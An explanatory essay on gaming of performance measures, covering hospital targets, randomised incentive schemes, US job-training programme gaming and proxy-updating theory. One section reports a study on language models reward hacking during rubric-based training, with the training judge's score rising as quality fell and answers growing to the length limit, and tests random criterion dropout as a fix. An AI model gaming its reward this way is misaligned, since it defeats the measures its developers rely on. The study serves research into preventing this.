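A fixed rule for combining scores lets an agent learn exactly which trade-offs raise its score. A designer can withhold that knowledge by keeping the measures secret, choosing the measures or their weights at random, or choosing them after the work is finished. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended secrecy for civil service examinations. He argued that if candidates could not know which part of the subject the examiners would test, aptitude would be "of equal necessity in relation to every part". In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote this argument and work out when it holds for paid work.

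### What English hospitals did to their targets

In 2001 the British government began publishing yearly star ratings for public health organisations in England, based on about 50 targets and indicators. A poor rating could cost managers their jobs. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess them. In the third year a new regulator published the list of targets partway through the year, and there were calls to publish the full formula before each year began.

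In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) cite official figures in which the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. Some of this improvement was probably real, since auditors also found that shorter visits had made patients more satisfied. But Bevan and Hood collected many cases of gaming, and unpredictable measures would have helped with only some of them.

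| What the organisations did | Would unpredictability have helped? |
|---|---|
| A third of ambulance services altered response times so that crews appeared to meet an eight-minute target | No, because staff could alter whichever records counted |
| Hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations for the period when officials measured waiting times | Yes, if nobody knew the dates |
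| Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed | Only if another possible measure could tell a trolley from a ward bed |
| One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years | Only if follow-up appointments might have counted |

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes a 2006 audit which found that six of 31 ambulance services were still recording response times wrongly for the most urgent calls. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's urgency after the job was over. The natural remedy is to check the data, which Bevan and Hood also recommend.

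Their more unusual proposal was to make the assessment less predictable. They mention the (probably apocryphal) Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether the planners would weigh the nails or count them, making only enormous ones would have been risky. The government could publish in advance how it will choose the measures, and publish the chosen measures afterwards, which would make targets "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time".

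Bevan and Hood wanted some of the assessment to stay predictable. An inspection on a known date encourages an organisation to examine itself beforehand, and managers who can predict nothing may treat the whole assessment as a lottery. Bevan and Hood suspect that publishing the targets made gaming worse, but nobody audited the data systematically, so we can't tell from the star ratings how much the earlier vagueness had helped.

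### Why a coin toss can balance effort

Ederer and colleagues' model shows what an employer gains and loses from this kind of uncertainty. An agent works on two tasks. Effort on one is λ times as costly to the agent as effort on the other, and only the agent knows which task is which. If a is effort on the less costly task and b is effort on the more costly one, the agent's total cost is ½(a + λb)². The employer has a noisy measure of each task and wants both done. When b is the smaller effort, her benefit is (a + δb)/(1 + δ), so a larger δ means she cares more about balance.

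Suppose first that the employer publishes a linear pay rule, with a fixed rate for each measure. If the rates are equal, the agent does only the easier task, even if it is just 1% easier. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would make the agent willing to do both, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Letting agents choose between two rules doesn't solve the problem either. A rule with extra pay for task two, meant for agents who find it harder, is even more attractive to agents who find it easier, and they would then do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear rules can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

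Now suppose that the employer commits to toss a coin, and the agent learns the result only after working. One pay rule gives β per unit of task one and kβ per unit of task two, and the other swaps the two rates. If k is 0, only the drawn task pays, so an agent who has worked on one task alone earns either a lot or nothing. A risk-averse agent can insure against this by making the two efforts more equal, because equal efforts earn the same under either rule, apart from measurement noise. When the agent works on both tasks, the efforts satisfy

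a + λb = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ)

a − b = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r is the agent's risk aversion. The table shows the efforts when one task is 20% costlier than the other (λ = 1.2) and only the drawn task pays, at a rate of 1.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
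| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The employer has to compensate the agent for the extra risk. Some of that risk comes from the coin, but its result hardly matters once the efforts are nearly equal. Measurement noise usually costs the employer more. When pay depends on both measures, good luck on one can cancel bad luck on the other, but this can't happen when pay depends on a single drawn task. If the noise in the two measures is independent, noise costs the employer about 2.4 times as much in this example as it would if the employer paid equally for both tasks and the agent bore the same cost of effort.

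The balance can still be worth what the employer gives up for it. Take an agent with r = 4, an employer with δ = 3, and independent noise with a variance of 0.02. By the paper's formulas, the employer's payoff is about 0.061 with the coin toss and 0.045 with the best published menu, using the best rates in each case. She would get 0.086 if she knew which task the agent preferred, so the coin toss recovers about two-fifths of the payoff she loses by not knowing.

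Ederer and colleagues prove that a well-designed coin toss beats every menu of published linear rules in three settings, provided that the employer values balance enough:

- The agent only slightly prefers one task. Under a published rule even a slight preference can decide where all the effort goes, but a small gamble is enough to outweigh it.
- The agent is very risk-averse and the measures are precise. The agent then insures almost completely, and the precision keeps the cost of noise down.
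- The noise in the two measures is very small or almost perfectly correlated. Spreading pay over both measures then removes little risk, so the employer can make the two rules as different as she likes.

In all these settings, the employer does almost as well as if she knew the agent's preference. The proofs cover limiting cases, and the paper's numerical results show the same pattern in less extreme ones.

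A published rule works better than the coin under any of three conditions. If the employer knows which task the agent finds more burdensome, she can pay more for that task. If the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, the coin adds risk without balancing effort. And if the agent's preference between the tasks is at least as strong as the employer's desire for balance (δ ≤ λ), balanced effort isn't worth inducing.

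The restriction to linear rules also matters. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a published nonlinear formula could give the agent the same incentives for less money, because the agent would not bear the risk of the coin flip. They set such formulas aside because people find them hard to understand. That is a reasonable defence for pay schemes, but a developer training an AI model can compute a reward with any formula.

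The employer can also wait until she has seen both results before choosing the pay rule. She will want the cheaper rule, which gives the higher rate to whichever task has the lower result, so the agent loses more pay by neglecting a task. An earlier version of the paper found that choosing this way balances the agent's effort more than a coin flip does and leaves the employer at least as well off.

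### Agents that maximise their expected score

The agent with no risk aversion in the table above ignores the harder task completely. It cares only about average pay, so a coin toss between two pay rules is equivalent to a single rule that pays their average.

The same is true of a policy that maximises its expected reward. Let the reward be wA + (1 − w)B, where A and B are proxy scores and w is a random weight that doesn't depend on the answer. If w averages w̄, the expected reward is w̄A + (1 − w̄)B, the same as if the designer had fixed the weight at w̄. Suppose a policy can write either a lopsided answer that scores 9 on A and 1 on B or a balanced answer that scores 4.5 on both.

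| How the designer scores the answer | Lopsided answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two proxies | 5 | 4.5 |
| One proxy drawn by coin toss, expected score | 5 | 4.5 |
| One proxy drawn by coin toss, expected square root of the score | 2 | 2.12 |
| The lower score, chosen afterwards | 1 | 4.5 |

The coin toss leaves the lopsided answer ahead by the same half point. The balanced answer wins if the agent is risk-averse, for example if it maximises the expected square root of its score. It also wins if the designer looks at both scores and counts the lower one, but that is the lowest-score rule from the previous section, not a random choice.

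Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards a higher average reward, so random weights give it no new reason to balance its answers. A developer who wants the effect of risk aversion can build it into the reward without any randomness. For example, adding the square roots of the two scores gives a reward of 4 for the lopsided answer and 4.24 for the balanced one.

This calculation only identifies the answers that score highest on average. Training takes thousands of small steps and may never reach those answers, so randomness could still affect which behaviors the policy learns along the way.

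### Dropping rubric criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this in August 2026 by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, and the science rubrics about 27. Each step works as follows:

1. The program drops a random fraction f of the prompt's criteria but always keeps at least three.
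2. The policy writes 16 answers, and the judge grades them on every criterion.
3. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
4. GRPO updates the policy, and the program makes a new draw for the next step.

The choice of which criteria to keep is called the mask, and all 16 answers to a prompt share one mask. With separate masks, the program might score one answer on its dosage advice and another on its plain language, and GRPO would compare unrelated scores. Sharing the mask also removes the need to correct for the number of criteria kept, because any such correction cancels when GRPO rescales the rewards within the group. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

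Yang and colleagues used two judges to detect reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to separate test questions with their own rubrics. Claude's grade is the *gold score*. A constant bias in either judge could shift its scores but could not make the gold score fall while GPT-4o-mini's score rose, although a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could. The gold score is therefore still a proxy, though a better one.

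Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 out of 100 around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The next table gives average gold scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Questions and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
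|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout raised scores on science questions by 2 to 7 points at every model size, and on medical questions by 0 to 3 points. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. A difference of 3 points can therefore arise by chance, so even the largest medical gain is doubtful.

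Quality in the dropout runs still fell from its peak. On science questions, the largest model lost 18.0 points with about 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with about half dropped, so dropout prevented at most a quarter of the decline. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5. Stopping it there would have left quality 10 points above the late average with dropout, although the developer would have needed the gold judge to know when to stop.

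When Yang and colleagues extended the largest model's training to two full passes through the data, the run with half the criteria dropped kept its lead over the ordinary run. It also usually had a higher gold score when the two were compared at points where the training judge wrongly credited the same share of criteria. Because each condition was run once, this is only modest evidence that dropout leads to a better policy rather than just slowing the same decline.

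### Why dropout might help

If the incentive is the same on average, the improvement needs some other explanation. Yang and colleagues examine the *advantage*, which is how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average for its group. For criterion k, let wₖ be its weight and dₖ the difference between the answer's mark (0 or 1) and the group's average mark. Before any rescaling, the advantage with the full rubric is u = Σ wₖdₖ. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, then

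expected advantage = (1 − f)u

variance of the advantage = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²dₖ².

The expected advantage shrinks by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO's rescaling removes that factor. As with two proxies, the draw favours the same answers on average as the full rubric.

The variance does differ between answers. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 4 from a single criterion, while another gains 1 from each of four criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 1/2, both have an expected advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout might slow broad improvement less than it slows the discovery of tricks that exploit a single criterion. The idea of dropping criteria comes from ordinary dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't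 rely on any one of them.

Yang and colleagues call this account "motivating intuition only", and there are good reasons for caution. The variance doesn't distinguish a trick from a single criterion that really matters, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. It also wouldn't do much to prevent padding, which can satisfy many criteria at once. Under this account, the variance should be equal at dropout rates of 40% and 60%, but on medical questions the largest model scored 0.4 points above the ordinary run at 40% and 0.5 points below it at 60%. Yang and colleagues say the model did worse at 60% because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters, but differences this small may also be due to chance.

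Part of Rubric Dropout's gain may also come from GRPO's rescaling, which can rebalance the criteria. The proof describes the advantage before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also changes with the mask. If only one criterion survived at each step, this division would give every criterion that separates the answers a similar influence, whatever its weight. The average update would then resemble that of GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Rubric Dropout keeps at least three criteria, so the effect is weaker. Comparing dropout with a fixed rubric that has rebalanced weights would help test this explanation.

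Changing the weights at every step is not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most. Its late gold score on medical questions was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric, though this result too came from a single run.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Random dropping works less well when several criteria reward almost the same thing. One medical rubric in the study had two criteria for giving the ages at which an elbow injury is most common. If the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, two duplicates both disappear only 25% of the time, and three all disappear only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour.

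*Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. Compared with independent dropout at the same rate, it raised late gold scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points on science questions and by 0.8 to 2.8 points on medical ones. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. Still, the science results fit Manheim's warning about adding measures that people can exploit in the same way. Choosing randomly among such measures creates little real uncertainty.

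### How long uncertainty lasts and what it can't reach

A measure becomes less secret with use because people learn from the rewards they receive. Manheim adds that officials who apply a secret measure may have a reason to help people cheat if their own superiors judge them by the results. Secrecy also works only if people understand the goal, since students who don't know the subject of a test have little reason to study for it. A policy in training never sees the mask, but over many steps it receives rewards for every criterion in the rubric, so it can learn what earns reward on average without predicting a particular draw.

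Keeping the agent unsure also makes the scheme less fair. In the coin-toss example, an agent with r = 4 earns about 0.23 or 0.19 for the same work, depending on the coin. Manheim suggests several ways to make such schemes more acceptable. The designer can fix the random procedure in advance or have an uninvolved third party make the choice. A designer who chooses after the fact can be limited to reweighting or discarding measures from a list everyone has seen. The threat of discarding a measure gives people a reason not to game it. These safeguards protect against arbitrary decisions, but they also let people work out which measures could never count.

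A feature that none of the candidate proxies measures has no chance of counting. If no criterion in a rubric responds to conciseness, for example, conciseness won't count at any dropout rate. Holmström and Milgrom would advise weakening the overall reward when important work goes unmeasured, but dropout doesn't do this, because GRPO restores the scale. The gold score can also miss such features, since the stronger judge grades against a rubric too. Late in training on science questions, every answer from the largest model trained without dropout ran to the length limit, and a rubric without a criterion for length would not penalise that.

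At the eye hospital, random weights on the existing targets would still have given follow-up appointments no weight. Adding these appointments to the list of possible measures, even if officials checked them only in some years, would have given managers a reason to protect them. Inspectors who visit in person can sometimes find problems that aren't on any list. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a staff member gave inspectors a useful tip during nearly every inspection.

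## Replacing measures that have been gamed

An organisation can also publish a measure, use it until people learn to game it, and then replace it. The best-documented case is a US job-training programme whose local managers gamed successive versions of the same target for about two decades.

### How measures run down

In 1994 the organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described a *performance paradox*, in which the measures that organisations use have only a weak correlation with actual performance. They blamed the tendency of measures to run down, meaning that a measure gradually stops separating good performers from bad ones. As van Thiel and Leeuw explain in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (2002), this can happen in four ways:

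- Positive learning: people improve until nearly everyone scores well.
- Perverse learning: people find out what the measure covers and neglect the rest.
- Selection: the organisation replaces poor performers with better ones, so the people who remain have similar scores.
- Suppression: the organisation ignores differences in performance.

Of these, only perverse learning leads to Goodhart failure. Positive learning and selection can be good news, even though they make the measure less useful. In one example from Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), the batting averages of the best and worst tenths of major-league baseball players have moved closer to the mean over the decades. Better training and tougher selection can produce that pattern without any gaming.

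When scores bunch together, managers look for a new measure. Meyer and Gupta observed that the new measure usually correlates only weakly with the old one. This is partly unavoidable, because a measure that closely tracked the old one would also fail to distinguish between people. But because the correlation is weak, each replacement is likely to shift effort to a different part of the job, and the work that the old measure protected may get worse.

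Van Thiel and Leeuw's examples from the public sector show that a measure can make performance look better or worse than it is. Britain's National Health Service once required that patients wait no more than two years for an operation. The recorded wait fell, but it was counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations. In the Netherlands, the police solved a smaller share of crimes while arresting more offenders. More people were committing crimes in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. The Dutch measure needed replacing as much as the British one did, even though the police had not gamed it.

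### Job-training targets in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres that trained poor and unemployed people to raise what they could earn over their working lives. Measuring that gain would have required estimating what each trainee would have earned without the training. An experiment that made such estimates at only 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million, according to Courty and Marschke (2003) in *Making Government Accountable*.

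The US Department of Labor therefore rewarded results that it could observe sooner. The main proxy was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. Others included their average wage and the cost per trainee placed in a job. The department adjusted each centre's target for local conditions, such as a weak job market. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that the average award in 1987 was 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was 57%.

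The department revised its rules several times, and centres adapted to each version:

| Period | Rule | What centres did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1982 act | Centres decided when a trainee had officially left | Kept some unsuccessful trainees on the books for two or three years after last contact |
| 1980s | Trainees had to leave within 90 days of their last service | Delayed the exit of trainees without jobs, in case they found one |
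| 1990s | The department measured employment and earnings over the three months after exit | Supported former trainees until the three months were over |
| From 2000 | The department measured results six months after exit and compared earnings before and after training | Chose whom to serve with the targets in mind, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors |

If a trainee had a job when the training ended, the centre's best strategy under the 90-day rule was to record the exit at once, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise, its best strategy was to wait until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. In Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Courty and Marschke estimate that timing exits this way raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

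Centres also had a choice at the end of each year, when some jobless trainees were usually still waiting to leave. Suppose the target is 64%, 200 trainees have left so far, and 20 more have finished training but have no job.

| Leavers with a job | Rate so far | Best choice for the 20 without jobs | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 of 200 | 72% | Record all 20 exits now, since the centre will still meet the target | 65.5% |
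| 134 of 200 | 67% | Record 9 now and leave 11 for next year | 64.1% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | Record all 20 now, since the centre has already missed the target | 54.5% |

Real centres behaved much like this. They recorded the exits of jobless trainees sooner when the centres were far above or far below their target, which is hard to explain as an effort to help the trainees.

Timing exits seems to have affected the training as well as the paperwork. The centres that timed exits most also produced the smallest earnings gains, perhaps because tracking exits took staff away from training, though badly run centres might also both time exits more and train people less well. The stronger evidence is that centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less.

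### What the revisions achieved

In 1990 the department replaced the exit-day measures and the cost measure with employment and earnings in the three months after exit. One reason was that government auditors had found that the old measures favoured quick job placement over lasting skills.

Courty and Marschke surveyed training centres in early 1994. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant question said that case managers now kept track of former trainees until the three months were over. One centre phoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or asked employers to be patient with new workers. All the administrators said that they stopped offering job placement and counselling after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but when it stopped suggests that the centres scheduled it around the measure.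 The survey was small, and most of the administrators answered from memory.

The two changes of 1990 also worked against each other. Heckman and colleagues describe research by Marschke which found that the later measurement date encouraged more of the intensive training that raises long-term earnings. The department had dropped the cost measure because it seemed to discourage long courses. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training, which was long and expensive but raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. The cost measure had apparently limited this less effective training, and removing it offset the gains from the later measurement date.

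The measures then stayed much the same until 2000, when a new law extended the follow-up period to six months and added a comparison of each trainee's earnings before and after the programme. This comparison can overstate the benefit of training, even though it looks closer to the goal. People often enter training just after their earnings have dipped, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were useless.

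Courty and Marschke see the sequence as trial and error that probably improved the measures. The case for improvement is fairly good, since each version covered a longer part of the trainee's working life. But no version compared trainees with similar people who had not been trained, so centres could always score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway.

### How a measure's link to the goal changes

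Marschke and Courty (2002) argue in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* that a designer can't avoid all this just by choosing a measure that has tracked the goal closely in the past. They expect the correlation to change once the measure carries a reward.

Suppose that a centre's employment rate equals its true success plus independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the rate and true success is then 0.71. The department starts to reward the rate, and centres game it to different degrees, again with a variance of 1. If each point of gaming directly adds one point to the rate but lowers true success by half a point, the correlation falls to 0.45. The department could not have seen this in past data, because nobody had a reason to game the rate before it carried a reward. The central banks Goodhart wrote about had the same problem with their most reliable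 measures of money.

*A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes a test that compares a measure's correlation with the organisation's goal before and after the organisation adopts the measure. Courty and Marschke applied the test to the follow-up measures used under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) and found some evidence of distortion.

The correlation can also fall without gaming. In the same example, suppose that nobody games the rate but weak centres catch up with strong ones, so that the standard deviation of true success halves. The correlation again falls to 0.45. Meyer and Gupta call this positive learning, and treating it as misconduct would be a mistake. The test also requires an estimate of the goal itself, which most organisations don't have.

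### How often to replace a measure

*Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) shows that it can be better to replace a measure before anyone has gamed it than to wait for gaming to appear, as trial and error requires.

In this model, a firm wants a worker to do two tasks. The firm sees the output and one performance measure. Each measure is more sensitive to one of the tasks, called the critical task, but neither the firm nor the worker knows which task that is. A worker who skips the critical task is always caught, and the relationship ends. A worker who does only the critical task escapes notice with probability p. A worker who skips a task at random therefore escapes notice with probability p/2, and one who escapes learns that the skipped task is not critical. From then on, the worker can skip that task and escape notice with probability p.

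Replacing the measure makes this knowledge useless, because either task is equally likely to be the critical one for the new measure. In the model, replacement has a cost and no other benefit, so the firm wants to do it as rarely as it can. How rarely it can do so depends on how much the worker values the future of the job.

Suppose that doing both tasks produces 10 in each period and costs the worker 6, that doing one task costs 2, that p is 0.8, and that a new measure costs 0.2. The paper's conditions then give these policies:

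| Value of next period relative to this one | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Never replace the measure |
| 0.68 | Replace it with a probability of about 12% each period |
| 0.65 | Replace it with a probability of about 74% each period |
| 0.64 | End the relationship, because no rate of replacement is enough |

At 0.70, fear of losing the job is enough to keep the worker honest. At slightly lower values, the worker must also doubt that knowledge gained by cutting corners will stay useful. The probability of replacing a measure has to stay constant, because if the firm replaced measures often at first and then stopped, the worker could wait until the replacements ended and start learning then.

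In this version, the worker never cuts corners, so every measure the firm discards still works. Li and colleagues compare this with General Electric, which periodically overhauled its evaluation system from the 1970s on to emphasise different goals, not because employees were gaming the existing one.

The best policy can change if workers learn a measure's weaknesses just by doing the job. In a simplified version of this case, the firm keeps each measure for a fixed time and then replaces it for certain, and a worker who learns early games the measure until then. The firm should replace it once the next period's expected payoff falls to

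v + δμ(1 − p)v/(1 − δ).

Here v is the average payoff from starting again with a new measure, minus the cost of replacement. δ is the value of next period relative to this one, and μ is the probability that the worker has already learned the weakness. With v = 4, δ = 0.7, μ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the threshold is about 4.9. The firm should therefore replace the old measure while it still yields more than 4 per period, because a worker who skips a task may fail badly enough to end the relationship. Li and colleagues think the job-training programme fits this version better, since the department changed its rules only after it had evidence of gaming.

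Replacing a measure in practice has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Meyer gives the example of a charity that tracks donations on a picture of a thermometer. Halfway through the campaign, the organisers can interpret the total mainly because they know how much they had raised by the same date in earlier years. A new measure has no such history. The designer may also misjudge what effect the old measure had, as the Department of Labor apparently did when it dropped the cost measure.

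### The proxy treadmill

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that proxy failure is a risk in any system that pursues a goal, including animals, brains and organisations. One consequence is the *proxy treadmill*, in which agents find ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, whoever relies on the proxy revises it, and the agents then look for ways to game the new one.

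A gamed measure could also be replaced without a designer. If peahens choose peacocks by their tails, the tail is a proxy for health. Evolution then favours peacocks with impressive tails whether or not they are healthy, and it also favours peahens that respond to something harder to fake.

According to a commentary published with the article, the treadmill should appear only under certain conditions. Evolutionary models give different results on whether signals stay reliable, which the commentary attributes to their different assumptions about Goodhart's law. One well-known possibility is that a signal stays reliable when it is harder to fake than to earn.

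The job-training measures moved some way in that direction. A centre could improve its employment rate on exit day just by choosing the day. To improve employment over several months, it had to help people stay in work or enrol people who would have stayed in work anyway. The later measures were therefore harder to fake, but centres could still game them through enrolment. A replacement that is harder to fake can bring a lasting gain, while the benefit of one that is merely unfamiliar ends once people have learned it.

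### When replacement works

How long a new measure helps depends on how quickly people learn to game it. General Electric's peer evaluations identified weak managers for the first few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone. The training centres had adapted to the 1990 measures by early 1994 at the latest. Those measures stayed in place until 2000, so the centres knew how to game them for at least six of the ten years.

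A simple calculation shows how learning time and cost interact. Suppose that people take L years to learn a measure, that gaming costs g in each year after that, and that a replacement costs k. If the organisation replaces the measure every T years, where T is at least L, the average yearly cost is

[g(T − L) + k]/T = g − (gL − k)/T.

Suppose gaming costs g a year, people take L years to learn to game a new measure, and introducing one costs k. A new measure then saves gL, so if gL is greater than k, the organisation should replace the old measure as soon as people have learned to game it. If gL is less than k, it should keep the old measure and accept the gaming. For example, if gaming costs $1 million a year and learning takes three years, a new measure saves $3 million, so it is worth buying at $2 million but not at $4 million.

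The organisation also has to notice the gaming. The Department of Labor could see from its records that some trainees had stayed enrolled for years after their last contact with a centre. The harm to earnings was much harder to detect, and good estimates required a randomised experiment. An organisation that notices gaming may still not need a new measure. If every centre inflates its figure by 11 points without harming training, the department can subtract 11 points. This doesn't work if some centres inflate more than others, or if the inflation takes up staff time.

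Finally, switching only helps if a better measure exists. Li and colleagues assume an endless supply of measures whose weaknesses are unrelated. The department had far fewer to choose from. It mostly lengthened the follow-up period, and enrolling people who were already likely to succeed still worked on every version.

When a feature can't be measured, it is hard to notice that it is being neglected and impossible to find a replacement measure that captures it. Lifetime earnings were expensive to estimate, but an experiment could do it. Suppose nothing could measure pupils' curiosity. If a teacher drops open discussion to drill arithmetic, scores rise and the records are all accurate, so the data don't show the loss. Even if the city suspects a problem, any test it switches to will also miss curiosity.

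The teacher also has nothing new to learn, because curiosity didn't count last year and still doesn't. For this feature, the learning time L is zero, so gL is zero, and even an easy replacement isn't worth making unless it helps with something else.

Li and colleagues analyse a related case in which the finished output is the firm's only useful measure. Once a worker discovers which task matters most for the output, that knowledge never goes out of date. If the firm can't offer strong enough incentives for both tasks, its best policy may be to tell the worker which one matters most and accept that the worker will stop doing the other.

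## When updating the proxy is guaranteed to help

The Department of Labor replaced its measures by trial and error, with no assurance that the next version would be better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, updating the proxy improves results on the true goal. In their extended model, the designer reviews the machine's work at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. The proxy can include only some of the goal's features at once.

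### What they prove

If nothing limits waste, the machine could ruin a feature outside the proxy before the first review. The only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3), so the best guaranteed gain is zero.

The other results assume more cooperative machines. An *efficient* machine lowers a feature outside the proxy only when doing so frees resources for the features inside it. In the recommender example, such a system may still reduce content diversity, but only to increase revenue or engagement.

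The designer must then choose which features to put in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the level of feature i, U is the goal and C is the use of resources. Sensitivity is how much the goal gains from one more unit of resources spent on that feature. In the recommender example, each feature uses resources equal to its square, so the sensitivity of a feature at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, that is 0.125 for revenue and engagement, 0.088 for well-being and 0.083 for diversity.

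By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, an efficient machine that raises the proxy also raises the goal, as long as it stays close to where it started. For each unit of resources it moves from diversity to revenue, the goal loses about 0.083 and gains about 0.125. The sensitivities change as the machine moves, but the resulting error shrinks with the square of the step, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to the step, so a small enough step always improves the goal.

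Proposition 4 combines these steps. At each review, the designer recalculates the sensitivities and builds a new proxy from the highest ones. The goal keeps improving if the machine can't leave the safe neighbourhood between reviews. For example, when the recommender optimised revenue plus engagement, the goal dropped below its starting value once the proxy passed about 11.7, so a review after that point would come too late.

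Even with frequent reviews, updating the proxy stops being guaranteed to help before the goal reaches its maximum. If the proxy has room for two features and the three to which the goal is most sensitive are tied, any choice leaves out a feature worth as much as the two included, and the machine may take resources from the omitted feature.

Adding a freeze removes this limit. In Proposition 5, the machine must hold constant every feature outside the proxy, and the designer always puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy. In the example, the machine first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5.10, which raises the goal from 19.66 to 19.85. It then trades well-being for engagement until both are at 4.90, which raises the goal to 19.996. Two more trades bring all four features to 5 and the goal to its maximum of 20.

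In the proof, the freeze keeps the goal from ever falling. The goal also can't rise forever, so it settles at some value. At that value, all the sensitivities must be equal, because otherwise another trade would raise the goal. If the goal has diminishing returns, and each equal increase in a feature takes at least as many resources as the one before, then no state is better than one with equal sensitivities and no resources left over.

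### What the designer has to know

These guarantees assume that the proxy can hold only a limited number of features at once, but that any feature can be included. They also assume that the designer sees the whole state of the world at every review and knows the goal well enough to calculate each feature's sensitivity. In the second trade above, the designer has to notice that well-being has become the least sensitive feature, add it to the proxy and give it the right weight.

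The theorems are therefore about omitted features. They fit a designer who could measure everything but can't build it all into one objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute this limit to engineering and cognitive constraints. Their example of community well-being fits less well, since they describe it as extremely challenging to measure.

### The ratchet

Suppose well-being is unmeasurable, so it can never enter the proxy. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the fact that an efficient machine never raises a feature outside the proxy, because the same resources could go to a feature inside it. Diversity can fall in a round when it is outside the proxy and recover in a later round when it is inside. But well-being is always outside, so it can only stay level or fall as the proxy rotates among the other three features.

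In the table below, the designer follows the rule of Theorem 3 as far as possible and always picks the two most sensitive of the three measured features, choosing revenue in a tie. In each round, the system takes 4 units of resources from each feature outside the proxy and divides resources equally between the two features in the proxy.

| Round | Proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | Goal |
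|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 5.66 | 14.00 | 19.66 |
| 1 | Revenue, engagement | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.66 | 5.29 | 14.60 | 19.89 |
| 2 | Revenue, engagement | 4.90 | 4.90 | 5.29 | 4.90 | 15.09 | 19.99 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5.29 | 5.29 | 4.90 | 4.47 | 15.48 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 4.90 | 5.48 | 4.00 | 15.85 | 19.85 |
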